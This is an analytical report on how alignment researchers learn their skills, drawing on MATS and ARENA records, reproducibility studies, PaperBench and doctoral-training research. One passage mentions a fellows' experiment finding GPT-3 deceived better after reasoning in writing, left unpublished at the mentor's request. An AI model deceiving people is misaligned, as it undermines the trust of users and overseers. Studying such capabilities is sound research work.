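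Wen and colleagues' study gives some reason to think that published results can teach this kind of judgement, at least to a language model. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs of research ideas, telling it which idea in each pair had won. Its accuracy on newer pairs rose from about 52% to 77%. GPT-3.5, an older model, gained much less from the same examples, reaching 54%. Wen and colleagues suspect GPT-4.1 did better because it reasoned better and knew more about recent research. If people are similar, prediction exercises may do little for a beginner who doesn't yet know the field.

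It's also unclear whether a person could learn the same thing from a realistic number of examples. The experts took nine minutes per pair, so 6,000 pairs would take about 23 40-hour weeks. Researchers publish their successes more often than their failures, so someone who practices only on papers may come to expect most ideas to work. They also get no practice at deciding whether a question is worth asking, because every paper addresses a question that researchers had already decided was worth asking.

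### Theoretical work

Experiments at least give empirical researchers frequent, quick feedback. Theorists can check a proof line by line or by computer, but they have no quick way to confirm that a definition captures the right concept. Suppose a researcher defines an honest model as one that never states a falsehood. They could prove a correct theorem about such models, yet the definition would still include a model that misleads people by leaving things out. A colleague might point this out within a minute, so learners can quickly discover that a definition is wrong, but not that it is right, because a definition that has survived a year of objections may still fail on the next one. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) include such questions among those with no accessible true answer, but argue that people can still judge individual arguments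 about them. In one of their examples, three of the paper's authors rated two objections to the same philosophical argument, and all three gave one objection at most 0.05 out of 1 and the other at least 0.95.

People learning theoretical research may therefore depend even more on conversation. Mark Xu's *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* (2022) tries to give them a concrete picture of the work, because Xu thinks people lack one for theory more than for experiments. Most of it came from long conversations with Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center. Readers get some of what Xu learned from those conversations, but they can't ask Christiano about a definition they have written themselves. This may be one reason mentors at the center often spend more time with fellows than other mentors do. But frequent meetings don't suit every stage of theoretical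 work. Darwin took about a year to get from understanding how breeders select animals to the idea of natural selection. He read, wrote and talked to breeders throughout, but for most of that year he would have had little obvious progress to show a mentor.

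## Evidence on which skills written material leaves out

Nobody seems to have compared a group taught a research skill from a text with a group taught the same skill by a mentor. The closest evidence is indirect. For example, MATS's records give some idea of whether people who arrive with the skills that written exercises teach best, such as coding, go on to do better research.

### Coding scores and mentors' ratings

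An anonymous analysis of the records of five MATS cohorts appeared online in May 2026 as 31 short reports with an overview. It includes the survey of former fellows described earlier. MATS doesn't seem to have confirmed the reports publicly, but they are probably genuine, since they rely on application scores and mentors' ratings that only MATS would normally have. However, some of their figures are inconsistent with each other, and some of the conclusions don't match the tables.

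*Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the scores of applicants to the seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts on a timed coding test with whether they got in, and with how mentors later rated those who did. The measure for admission is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen admitted applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. A useless test has an AUC of 0.5, and one that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUC of 1. The measure for ratings is a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 when two rankings are unrelated.

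| Cohort | Applicants (admitted) | AUC for admission | Fellows with ratings | Correlation with mentors' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 499 (60) | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8 | 894 (72) | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9 | 924 (117) | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

The test predicted admission fairly well, probably in part because reviewers could see the scores. But fellows with higher scores didn't get better ratings. Across the three cohorts combined, the correlation between score and rating was about −0.09, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.23 to 0.06, so a strong positive relationship among fellows is unlikely.

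One explanation is that fellows need a certain level of coding skill to get in, and how well they do after that depends on other things. This would fit Nanda's view that judgement takes longer to learn because feedback on it is slower. But the admissions process could produce the same pattern even if better coders do make better researchers.

### How admission can hide a real benefit

Mentors rated only people who had met the selection standard. Few of them can have been poor programmers, so there was less variation in coding skill for the ratings to reflect.

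Admission also creates a trade-off between strengths among fellows, because someone who gets in with a weak coding score is probably strong in something else. Suppose one fellow is an excellent programmer who has never done research, and another is an average programmer with two published papers. MATS might admit both, and their mentors might rate them equally. Coding skill would then seem not to matter, although the first fellow would have done worse without it.

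A rough model shows how much this could hide. In it, MATS admits the best tenth of applicants, gives every quality the weight it deserves, and relies on coding just enough to produce an AUC of 0.73, the average in the table. Half the variation in performance comes from things no application reveals, such as how well the project suits the fellow. If scores follow a bell curve, coding would correlate with performance at 0.30 among all applicants but only 0.07 among those admitted. A cohort of about 70 fellows is too small to distinguish 0.07 from zero. If reviewers gave coding about a quarter more weight than it deserved, the correlation would disappear.

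The ratings are weak evidence of this trade-off. Mentors scored fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to MATS's mission. Coding scores correlated negatively with commitment in all three cohorts (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). This is probably because applicants who were strong in one could get in despite being weaker in the other, rather than because learning to program makes people care less about safety.

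Another result shows how little a test can predict within such a select group. Anthropic and OpenAI gave some applicants for summer 2026 a five-hour research engineering task, and 87 people finished it. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of only 0.15 (95% interval −0.08 to 0.36) between their results and their scores on MATS's coding test, which by then was a custom version. Scores on two tests of engineering skill should correlate more strongly than that in a broad population. If they barely correlate in this group, the lack of a link between coding scores and mentors' ratings is weak evidence that coding doesn't matter. The low correlation could also mean that one of the tests is bad.

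The overview recommends that MATS drop the coding test or rely on it less. The results are a reason to stop ranking strong candidates by small differences in their scores, but they can't show what would happen if MATS admitted people who code badly, because it rarely does. For the program that starts in January 2027, MATS assessed applicants to its empirical track on research taste and technical implementation, and still included a coding assessment that takes three to five hours.

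Other selective programs have the same difficulty. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied students in MD-PhD programs. None of the measures from their applications predicted how they did in the program or how much research they did later, even in a comparison of the top and bottom fifths.

### What else the applications predict

MATS asked its summer 2026 applicants which kinds of AI safety activity they had taken part in, such as structured courses and research programs. The number of kinds barely predicted whether any mentor would rank an applicant as someone they wanted; *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* gives an AUC of 0.525 across 2,203 applicants. Years of involvement predicted this a little better, with an AUC of 0.597.

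This count is crude because someone who took one short course and someone who spent two years in a research program each get one point. It would be more useful to know whether people who had worked through a curriculum like ARENA's did better than people who hadn't. MATS asked for the names of courses and programs, but a bug in the form swapped the two follow-up questions, which made many of the answers unreliable.

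Applicants also put a list of AI risks in order of importance, and MATS scored how closely their order matched its own. Among applicants who scored in the top fifth, mentors ranked 15.1%, compared with 3.8% in the bottom fifth. The difference is fairly large for something people can learn by reading. But it concerns who gets chosen, and reading MATS's preferred answer wouldn't necessarily make anyone a better researcher.

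*What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* uses one statistical model to estimate how much of the variation in mentors' ratings several parts of the application explain together. They explained 8% in the seventh cohort (57 fellows), 34% in the eighth (67) and 26% in the ninth (55). The report's text gives the figure as "under 25%", which is wrong for the eighth and ninth cohorts. The summary of the cross-cohort reports also gives smaller samples for the seventh and eighth cohorts, 37 and 58 fellows.

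Any model with several predictors will explain some of the variation among 60 people by chance. Chance would account for around 5–9% in the seventh cohort and 11–17% in the other two, depending on how the predictors are counted, so the seventh cohort's 8% is no more than chance could produce. The model for that cohort used only the coding score, education and a rough count of skills. The later models added reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation, and research independence seemed to help in both cohorts. People who have already done research on their own may have learned something that a coding test misses, but this is only a suggestion because the cohorts also differed in other ways.

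The remaining 66–92% includes the match between fellow and mentor, the difficulty of the project, how generously each mentor scored, and everything the application measured badly, so it shouldn't be treated as the share of research skill that can't be learned from text.

### What mentors' ratings measure

The ratings don't separate one research skill from another very well. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* looked for patterns in the four scores that each mentor gave. The main pattern explained between 60% and 69% of the variation in four cohorts, compared with the little more than a quarter expected if the scores were unrelated. A fellow who scored highly for research execution usually scored highly on the other three as well.

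That may be a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every score, or able fellows may be good at most things. Either way, a high score for execution is weak evidence about execution in particular, and the ratings won't show whether a fellow is good at debugging but poor at choosing experiments.

Fellows' written research plans are also a poor guide to their performance. In one cohort, graders gave most of the marks for explaining why a project would reduce risk. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compared the grades with mentors' ratings and found correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in the seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts. The grades' correlations with later publication were also close to zero. Making a good case for a project on paper and carrying one out may be largely separate skills. But the grading rules changed between cohorts, and noise in both sets of scores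 would also lower the correlations.

MATS's newer test of research taste may eventually be more informative. It was optional in summer 2026, and 393 applicants in the final stage took it. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that mentors ranked 47% of those who exceeded expectations on it and 12% of those who fell below them. The scores had almost no correlation (0.03) with a combined score for research record, technical ability and soft skills, so the test seems to measure something the rest of the application misses. It could instead be mostly noise, but its link with mentors' choices makes that less likely. Mentors had not yet rated that cohort when the analysis was written in May, but MATS could now compare their ratings with the test scores.

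The records fit the view that coding skill gets people into a mentored program and something else determines how well they do there. Coding skill could also keep mattering after admission, with its effect hidden because the people selected have a narrow range of coding scores. To distinguish between these explanations, MATS would have to admit some applicants at random from a wider range of scores, which would be expensive and perhaps unfair to their mentors.

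### Repeating research from the paper alone

Attempts to repeat published research give more direct evidence of what written material lacks. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) reported trying to implement the methods of 255 papers without looking at the authors' code. He generally counted a paper as reproduced if his code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. He reproduced 162 of the papers, or 63.5%.

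Raff sent questions about 50 papers to their authors. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied and one of the 24 whose authors didn't.

The apparently enormous benefit of a few emails may partly reflect differences between the authors who replied and those who didn't. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) points out that authors who knew their results would hold up might have been more willing to help, and that large replication studies in other fields found no similar benefit from involving the original authors. Raff adds that getting a reply may have made him try harder. He also probably wrote more often about papers that were giving him trouble. Of the 205 papers whose authors he didn't contact, he reproduced 139, or 68%.

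Even so, some of the effect is probably real, because the problems Raff remembers are ones an author could easily solve. Some papers described a step ambiguously or left it out. Others gave an equation but not the derivative needed to train the model, and his own derivation didn't produce the same results. Others omitted a setting that mattered a lot. He listed these problems from memory because he hadn't recorded why each attempt failed, but his counts support the last one. He reproduced 72% of papers that fully specified their settings or how the authors chose them, and 38% of those that didn't.

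Collins's laser builders needed visits partly because nobody had noticed which details mattered. Raff, by contrast, could often get what a paper lacked by asking its authors, and an emailed answer is also written material. In these cases, the papers lacked an answer to a particular reader's question. A better paper might have included some of those answers, and a written curriculum can collect them over time, as ARENA's writers do when they turn their own confusion into hints.

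A short outline of an algorithm doesn't always make a paper easier to reproduce. Raff reproduced 73% of papers that had no code-like outline of the algorithm, but only 40% of those with a terse list of steps. Perhaps authors who write a short list feel they have explained the method and so leave detail out of the rest of the paper. Raff also reproduced 68% of papers with public code and 59% of those without, a difference that could easily be chance. Raff never looked at the code, so this comparison doesn't measure how useful the code itself would have been.

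The study's obvious weakness is that Raff did all the work himself, and someone with a different background might have failed on other papers. He also chose many well-known methods, for which he could consult lecture notes. Success also depends on patience, since one paper took him four and a half years of occasional work. *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020) uses his data to study how long a reproduction takes instead of whether it succeeds. The time taken is more useful to anyone deciding whether to find a mentor, because a newcomer with three months can't spend years looking for a missing setting.

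Raff's results by topic are mixed news for alignment research. He reproduced 27 of the 28 deep learning papers he tried, the topic closest to what alignment researchers do, and he partly credits software libraries that have made such work easier. But he failed on all ten papers that needed a cluster of computers, even though he had access to one. He suspects that papers leave out too much about how to organise the machines. Ten papers is a small sample, but the result fits the earlier point that people learn to run large training jobs mainly by doing it.

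### Newer tests with code and AI agents

Public code fixes some of these problems. *CORE-Bench* (2024) looked at reports from a 2022 challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce machine learning papers. Of the 28 papers whose code and data were fully available, volunteers reproduced ten only in part. The standard was strict, since at least one of the ten partial reproductions confirmed the paper's main idea but got a different accuracy.

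*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could replicate 20 papers from a leading machine learning conference without using the authors' code. The conference had chosen these papers for special presentations, yet the team still supplied a list of clarifications from the authors with each one. The team then worked with the authors to divide the replications into 8,316 small requirements, such as training a certain model with certain settings.

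The team also recruited eight people who had or were studying for a machine learning PhD. Three people attempted each of four papers, choosing ones they felt confident about, and the person who had done best after a week continued. On the three papers with 48 hours of work, the best attempts met 41.4% of the requirements, weighted by importance. This gives an idea of how much work remains for a skilled reader who has a paper and the authors' clarifications but no one to ask. It doesn't measure how much of the necessary information was missing from the text, because the participants might have done much more with more time.

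In the team's main setup, the best AI agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0% across all 20 papers. OpenAI's o1 reached 24.4% in a second setup that kept agents from stopping early. In June 2026, LLM Stats' *PaperBench* listed Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, at 63.5%. That score may not be comparable with the earlier ones, because it may come from an easier version of the test, also made by Starace and colleagues, that checks only whether the code looks right, without running it. In the second setup, o1 scored 43.4% on that version. Newer models may also have seen the papers' original code in training.

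The 20 papers haven't changed since 2024, so if much of the improvement is real, it suggests that what a paper leaves out depends on who reads it. A reader who has seen thousands of similar experiments can guess a missing learning rate, while a beginner may not realise that it's missing. Written exercises could therefore help newcomers learn more from the papers they read later, even if those papers are just as incomplete.

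These tests all start from a finished paper, so they measure whether someone can reproduce an experiment but not whether they could have chosen to run it.

### Who helps doctoral students improve

The best long-term evidence on research training comes from biology. In *Postdocs’ Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students’ Skill Development*, Feldon, Litson and colleagues (2019) followed 336 students at 53 American universities from the start of their PhDs in 2014. Each year for four years, students submitted a research proposal or report they had written alone. Two raters, who didn't know whose work they were reading, scored it on 12 skills, including forming testable hypotheses, choosing controls, analysing data and considering other explanations for a result. The same skills matter in alignment research, and blind scores are better evidence of them than self-ratings.

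Students also described who did what in their laboratory. The researchers used answers from the second year, when most students had settled in a permanent laboratory, to predict whose skills would grow.

Growth was more likely when postdocs (researchers who have recently finished a PhD) took an active part in laboratory discussions. The odds of steady improvement over the four years were 4.2 times as high when they did, and active participation by senior students had a similar association with improvement between the third and fourth years. Neither the mere presence of postdocs in the laboratory nor what the faculty advisers did, by the students' accounts, significantly predicted growth.

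Feldon and colleagues say that active postdocs make steady improvement over four times as likely, but this overstates the difference because 4.2 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If 20% of students would improve steadily without active postdocs, multiplying the odds by 4.2 raises the figure to 51%, about two and a half times as many. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval for the odds ratio from 1.6 to 11.1.

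The study also does not show that the postdocs caused the improvement. Good laboratories may attract both talkative postdocs and promising students, and the team tested many possible predictors, so one or two may have stood out by chance. Advisers may also matter in ways the survey missed, since they choose the postdocs and decide whether the group has regular discussions.

Interviews with 82 of the students make the finding more plausible. In about half of the interviews, students described postdocs as valued mentors or teachers, most often for hands-on instruction and feedback. *Biomedical Ph.D. Students Enrolled in Two Elite Universities in the United Kingdom* similarly reports that 26 of 32 doctoral students in Britain and the United States said they got the technical knowledge for their experiments mainly from postdocs or more senior students.

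If this carries over to alignment research, a newcomer may need little of a famous researcher's time and get more help from a slightly more experienced colleague who is around every day and joins the group's discussions of results. That colleague could be another fellow at MATS or a teaching assistant at ARENA.

The study by Feldon and colleagues has no group that learned from text alone, so it can't show that discussion teaches something text couldn't. It also gives reason to doubt that supervised research always works, since about half the students had flat or slightly declining scores over four years even though all of them did research with an adviser. But the study didn't measure bench skills, the biological equivalent of running experiments on a computer, so students with flat scores may have improved a lot at those.

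### Sorting the skills

The table below sorts research skills by how well people seem to learn them from written material, including code. "Unmeasured" means that no study has tested the question, though there may be good arguments either way. The evidence from replications comes from research papers, which are written for other experts, so a text written to teach could do better.

| Skill | How well text carries it | Evidence and main weakness |
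|---|---|---|
| Writing and debugging small pieces of model code | Well | Automatic tests give quick feedback, and self-ratings rose in three ARENA courses. Those participants also had teachers. |
| Rebuilding a published method | Partly | Raff reproduced 63.5% of 255 papers, working alone. The best attempts by PhDs met 41.4% of requirements in 48 hours (Starace and colleagues), on only three papers. |
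| Reproducing a result with the authors' code and data | Partly | Volunteers fully reproduced 18 of 28 papers (*CORE-Bench*). The standard was strict. |
| Designing a test that measures what it should | Partly | ARENA's evaluations week gave participants more confidence but little feedback on quality. This rests on surveys. |
| Working out details a paper omits | Poorly, unless somebody answers questions | Raff reproduced 22 of 26 papers when authors replied and 1 of 24 when they didn't. Authors with sound results may reply more. |
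| Running experiments across many machines | Poorly | Raff reproduced none of ten papers that needed a cluster. The sample is tiny and the papers date from before 2018. |
| Knowing what other groups are trying or have dropped | Poorly | Participants at ARENA and MATS say they learned this in conversation. Nobody has measured it. |
| Forming hypotheses, choosing controls and considering other explanations | Unmeasured | Students improved more where postdocs joined discussions (Feldon and colleagues), but no group learned from text alone. |
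| Choosing a project and knowing when to drop it | Unmeasured | Feedback is slow, which favours mentoring in theory. MATS's taste test predicts who gets chosen, but there is no published comparison with later work. |
| Judging whether a result makes AI safer | Unmeasured | Experienced researchers disagree, so there is no agreed answer to test learners against. |

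## How long newcomers take to work independently

No study has compared how long similar people take to learn alignment research with and without a mentor. A study of doctors shows that such a comparison is possible. *A matched cohort examination of publication rates among clinical subspecialty fellows* (Ehlers, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) matched doctors in a research training program with peers who hadn't done such training, and compared how long each group took to reach a 15th publication. For alignment research there are only recommended timetables, individual accounts, and records of who has published.

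Newcomers also differ in how much research experience they start with. Many begin self-study with none, whereas 28% of the fellows at MATS in winter 2023–24 had a PhD or were working on one. A fellow who works independently after a year at MATS may have spent several years learning to do research before joining.

### From the basics to a first project

Nanda's 2025 advice for people teaching themselves interpretability has the fastest timetable. He recommends spending at most a month on the basics, which include building GPT-2 and learning the main techniques. Learners then spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that, they work in sprints of one or two weeks and continue a project only if it looks promising. On this schedule, a learner would move beyond reproducing known results within a month and start choosing more ambitious projects within about two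 months.

Nanda's month is advice about when to move on to research, not a measurement of how fast people learn. He assumes that learners already know Python and some machine learning, and he wants them to start research while they still have a lot to learn. ARENA's participants guessed that the material in its four taught weeks would have taken them 9.6 weeks to learn on their own, but Nanda's month covers only the essentials.

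*Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant* describes a software engineer who took longer. The engineer had three to four years of programming experience but little or none in machine learning, and used a grant to study mathematics, reinforcement learning, transformers and alignment for five months before MATS admitted them.

An assigned project can also take far longer than planned if the newcomer can't tell a bug from a result. Beth Barnes, who later ran the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, describes such a case in an appendix to Lawrence Chan's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*. During a research internship, Barnes spent most of a summer on an apparent problem with the algorithm that was actually a bug Barnes had introduced at the beginning. Barnes had a supervisor, but didn't understand how the supervisor's code worked.

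### Reaching original research alone

*The Leaky AI Safety Pipeline* describes how its author, a newcomer, published a first AI security paper in 2026 without a mentored program. The author and one collaborator, also an independent researcher, took about eight months. They spent two weeks checking that the idea could work, four months building and testing it, and four months writing. A workshop at a security conference then accepted the paper. The author had no mentor in the field, only strategic advice from people in other fields.

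This is a good example of someone choosing a project and carrying it through, but eight months underestimates how long it takes to learn to do that, because it leaves out what the author learned beforehand, including from earlier projects they dropped when the work got difficult. That experience made them disagree with Nanda's advice to change projects by default. They think newcomers should commit to one problem and keep trying new ideas when the first ones fail. Committing probably leads to a first paper sooner, while changing projects may help newcomers learn to choose projects sooner because it gives them more practice.

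Chan gives a longer estimate. He has known many people who went from little background in mathematics or computer science to doing novel, interesting research "over the course of a few years, primarily via self-study". He doesn't say how many people did this, how many hours they studied, or how many others tried. Chan also took years himself, though he wasn't mainly self-taught. He heard about AI safety in 2014, before he could program, then took a degree, started a PhD and worked at Redwood Research. By the time he wrote the essay, he had been involved in more than five papers he was proud of in one year.

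People who succeed are more likely to write about it, but there are accounts of failure too. *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) describes its author's four-year attempt to become an alignment researcher before leaving the field. *The Leaky AI Safety Pipeline* describes roughly a dozen of its author's friends who took courses from BlueDot, an organisation that teaches the basics of AI safety online. Very few have published peer-reviewed technical work on AI safety so far. Many applied to fellowships like MATS and none got in, and those who gave up on research blamed a lack of mentoring and guidance. A dozen friends are not a representative sample, but an average time to first paper based only on people who published one would leave most of them out and make self-study look faster than it is.

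### The timetable at MATS

Mentored programs have a fixed schedule. The main MATS program lasts 10 to 12 weeks, and most fellows then continue for another 6 to 12 months, for a total of about 8 to 15 months. MATS's *Summer 2025* describes fellows as becoming more independent throughout the main program. MATS expects them to work "with high autonomy" in the extension, which begins after about three months.

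In winter 2023–24, MATS rated research taste on a ten-point scale, which is the closest thing to a measurement of whether newcomers can work independently. A fellow at 5 can tell when they are stuck but can't necessarily find a better direction. A fellow at 8 "can typically identify and pursue fruitful research directions independently", which is close to the third step, choosing a project. Halfway through the ten weeks, mentors rated their fellows 7.2 on average. Fellows' average rating of themselves rose by 1.35 points from the start to the end.

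If those two figures can be combined, and fellows improved at a steady rate, the average fellow arrived at about 6.5 and left at about 7.9. The average fellow would then have been just short of independence after ten weeks, but would have had most of the ability on arrival. The calculation is rough because it mixes mentors' ratings with fellows' ratings of themselves. Mentors also helped direct the projects of the fellows they rated, so some of the good decisions they saw may have been partly the mentors' own.

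Many fellows still didn't seem fully independent during the four-month extension in 2024. MATS reported that their common difficulties had more to do with research methodology and the details of machine learning than with basic programming. They often had to work things out by trial and error. Most considered this a natural part of becoming a researcher, but some wanted more technical mentoring or pair programming sessions.

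One track of the new MATS Residency is for capable researchers who want to develop an independent research agenda, and it lasts two years. Another is for experienced people from neighbouring fields and excludes anyone new to research. MATS evidently doesn't expect everyone to have their own agenda by the end of a fellowship.

### When fellows publish

Two sources record how many fellows have published. In the survey from the third quarter of 2025, former fellows reported their own publications to MATS. The other source is a tracker of fellows' papers. *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, part of the anonymous May 2026 analysis of MATS's records, summarises the tracker. Both sources group people by the last part of MATS they attended and label the main program and the extension separately.

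| Cohort | Survey, 2025: main program | Survey, 2025: extension | Tracker, 2026: main program | Tracker, 2026: extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (summer 2023) | 70% of 10 | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| 5 (winter 2023–24) | 100% of 6 | 100% of 4 | 54% of 26 | 76% of 25 |
| 6 (summer 2024) | 64% of 11 | 83% of 12 | 62% of 42 | 94% of 33 |
| 7 (winter 2024–25) | 70% of 10 | 75% of 20 | 70% of 27 | 80% of 46 |
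| 8 (summer 2025) | 40% of 15 | 33% of 18 | 48% of 21 | 63% of 75 |
| 9 (early 2026) | no figure | no figure | 14% of 87 | no figure |

Recent MATS cohorts have had less time to publish, so their low rates don't mean that the program has got worse. Cohort 8 had only just finished the main program when the survey went out. Among its extension fellows, the share with a publication went from 33% in the survey to 63% in the tracker about eight months later. The two samples differ, but most of that rise probably reflects the time it takes to finish and release a paper. MATS also put off judging the impact of its summer 2023 fellows, which its staff said was hard to assess until 3 to 12 months after the program.

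The tracker is the better source because the survey's samples are tiny and people who had published were probably more likely to reply. All ten survey respondents from cohort 5 reported a publication, while the tracker has papers for only 33 of the 51 people it lists from that cohort.

The tracker also allows a rough estimate of the time to a first paper. By May 2026, nearly a year after they started, 57 of the 96 people listed from cohort 8 had at least one. Cohort 9 had started about four months before then, and 12 of its 87 had one. If the two cohorts are similar, the typical fellow's first paper appears between four months and a year after they start. The share with a paper then seems to level off, at 76% for cohort 6 and 77% for cohort 7. Some of the others may never have wanted to write a paper, particularly those working on policy.

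The year at MATS and the eight months for the two independent researchers measure different things. The MATS figure comes from the tracker, which includes fellows who never finished a paper, while the eight months come from an account written because the paper succeeded.

Across cohorts 5 to 8, the tracker has papers for 75% of fellows who did the extension and 59% of those who did only the main program. The extension fellows had more time and support, but MATS had also selected them, so the gap doesn't show how much the extension helped.

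A follow-up survey for the 2024 extension received 18 replies about five months after the extension ended. About 75% had released their research in some form, though MATS counted blog posts and code as well as papers. The share with a peer-reviewed paper is either about 43% or 57%, because MATS reports 57% once as a share of those who published and once as a share of the whole cohort.

### The 2024 survey of former fellows

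In an older survey, from early to mid-2024, MATS directly asked people who had attended its first four programs, between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023, whether the program had led them to publish sooner. Seventy-two people responded, 46% of those eligible. By then, 68% of respondents had published alignment research, most often as a LessWrong post.

When asked how MATS had contributed to their publication, 78% of respondents said that it possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without the program. Some said that MATS had helped them publish sooner, by more than six months (10%) or by one to six months (14%). Only 8% said that MATS had made the publication much better. These shares add up to more than 100%, so some respondents must have given several answers.

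The survey is more useful as a historical record than as a measure of how quickly newcomers progress. It combines "possibly" and "probably" answers, which hides how many people were fairly sure. Respondents whose papers wouldn't otherwise exist can't say how many months they saved. MATS was also much smaller then, and fewer than half of those eligible replied.

In a comment under the results, MATS said that it was separately researching where each former fellow had ended up working and would publish its findings. It doesn't seem to have published a full breakdown, but in 2025 it reported that 80% of fellows who had finished before that year were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded an organisation that was still active. These totals don't show how long fellows took to reach those positions.

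### What a paper or a job shows

A paper written on a mentor's question shows that a newcomer can carry out an assigned project, but not that they can choose one. Nanda says that people new to interpretability often publish at a top conference within a few months of joining his MATS stream. However, they have his weekly guidance, and part of what they learn is which ideas he thinks are worth pursuing. The publication rates in the table therefore mainly measure how long fellows take to complete the second step.

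Publication counts can also miss independent work. The software engineer who spent five months on self-study later joined MATS, and describes the experience in *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*. While waiting for their mentor, Owain Evans, to assign a project, the engineer and another fellow wondered whether GPT-3 would be better at deception if it reasoned in writing first. They found that it was, and wrote up the result within two days. Evans asked them not to publish it because it might help people improve AI capabilities, and they agreed.

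The same engineer's next year shows that getting a job is also weak evidence of independence. They moved into interpretability, where they found it hard to know what to do after the first one or two obvious experiments. They ended up doing engineering tasks for a collaborator, Joseph Bloom, who did nearly all the analysis. About a year and a half after they had started studying, the British government's AI task force hired them to work on evaluations, even though they hadn't been able to direct their own interpretability research. They had no such trouble in evaluations, so the time to independence may depend on the field as much as on the training.

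Whether someone gets a job also depends on how many jobs are available, as it does for Anthropic's fellows. Halfway through the winter 2023–24 program, mentors thought that 23 of the 56 fellows they assessed could get an offer from a safety team at an AI company within a year, if they wanted one. Many extension fellows had hoped to join a leading AI company, but in the follow-up survey at the end of 2024, MATS found no clear case of one who had planned to and did. Three of the 18 who replied had no paid position. The mentors may have been too optimistic, or the companies may have had few openings.

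Six of the 18 were doing independent research, but that label means only that they had no employer, so it doesn't show that they had reached the third step. Some independent researchers do excellent work, and others are doing it because they haven't found a job. The 2025 survey's job figures don't help either, because they list all 18 respondents from cohort 8's extension as working at leading AI companies when the extension was just beginning.

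### Counting projects without the mentor

A later project that the newcomer chose and completed without their mentor would be better evidence of independence. The European Research Council uses a version of this test for early-career grant applicants, who should have at least one publication without their PhD supervisor. Van den Besselaar and Sandström (2019), in *Measuring researcher independence using bibliometric data*, point out that applicants can easily meet this rule without being independent. A supervisor who knows about the rule can leave their name off a paper, and some applicants list papers co-written with a second supervisor.

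Their alternative combines two measures: whether the former supervisor is still central to the researcher's network of co-authors, and whether the researcher now publishes on topics the supervisor hasn't worked on. A fellow who joined a new group but kept extending their mentor's last paper would look independent by the first measure but not the second.

Complete separation from a mentor would be the wrong target, however. Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied over 500,000 pairs of mentors and mentees in chemistry, neuroscience and physics in *The independence paradox in scientific careers*. For each mentee, they calculated the share of topics on which the mentor had never published. Mentees whose work was moderately different from their mentor's had the greatest long-term citation impact, and the most successful often started in areas that were a sideline for their mentor. The study included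 only scientists with at least 20 papers, so it can't show what happened to people who left early. It still gives a reason not to treat a fellow as dependent just because they stay in their mentor's field.

*Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?* (2022) divided computer scientists into three groups by how independent of their advisor they became after their PhD. The most independent group averaged about four papers each during the PhD and wrote 49% of them with their advisor, compared with 61% and 69% in the other groups. Even they had only about two papers without their advisor by the end of the doctorate. By that standard, a fellow with one paper written without their mentor after a year at MATS would be doing very well.

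The least independent group had slightly more successful advisors, with an h-index (a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has) 9–10% higher. Perhaps it is worthwhile to keep working with a successful advisor. A MATS fellow who joins their mentor's team at Anthropic or Google DeepMind might likewise choose excellent projects for years without publishing anything without the mentor as a coauthor.

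Nobody seems to have counted such projects for MATS or any other alignment program. Methods that rely on large publication records wouldn't work yet, because most fellows have too few papers. Even in cohort 5, which finished more than two years before the tracker's figures, the median person had one paper. If it came from their MATS project, they have no other paper to examine, though some may have done later work that their employers didn't publish.

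MATS could do this count by hand because the numbers are so small. For each of the 51 people the tracker lists from cohort 5, someone could look for a project that the person led after MATS without a MATS mentor as co-author, then ask them who thought of the question. The date of the first such project would show how long the person took to reach the third step. People with no such project would stay in the calculation as not having reached that step yet. A similar count for people who finished ARENA's bootcamp would allow a first comparison, though the two programs admit different kinds of people.

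### Learning to supervise

There is even less evidence on how long people take to become supervisors. Nina Panickssery went from MATS fellow to MATS mentor within about three years, but one case isn't enough to tell what is typical.

People probably learn to mentor mainly by doing it. After mentoring for ten weeks in winter 2023–24, one mentor told MATS that the experience had advanced their development as a mentor by three to six months, and that they would take two or three interns the following summer instead of one or two.

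## Whether the programs cause their graduates' success

Most former MATS fellows work on AI safety or security, but MATS turns away most of its applicants, and some of the people it picks would probably have found such work without it.

Suppose 80 of a program's 100 graduates are working in the field 18 months later. If 60 of 100 equally strong people would be working in the field without the program, then the program raised the success rate by 20 percentage points. The other 60 points are a selection effect, which comes from whom the program admitted rather than what it taught them. If 85 of those equally strong people would be working in the field, then the program lowered the success rate by 5 points, even though 80% of its graduates succeeded.

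In BlueDot's 2022 alignment course, 123 graduates (37% of the cohort) work roughly full-time on AI safety, up from 18 when the course started. BlueDot estimates that only 20 of the additional 105, about 6% of the cohort, wouldn't be in the field without the course. It based this estimate on graduates' survey answers and earlier career plans, so it partly reflects their own guesses about what they would have done.

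### What the programs publish

In 2026 an evaluation specialist with no stake in any of the programs audited 17 of them, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot and the Anthropic Fellows Program. None had published a comparison group, followed up its rejected applicants, or chosen its measures of success before a cohort began. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, two published caveats alongside their main figure, and one gave its full cost per outcome.

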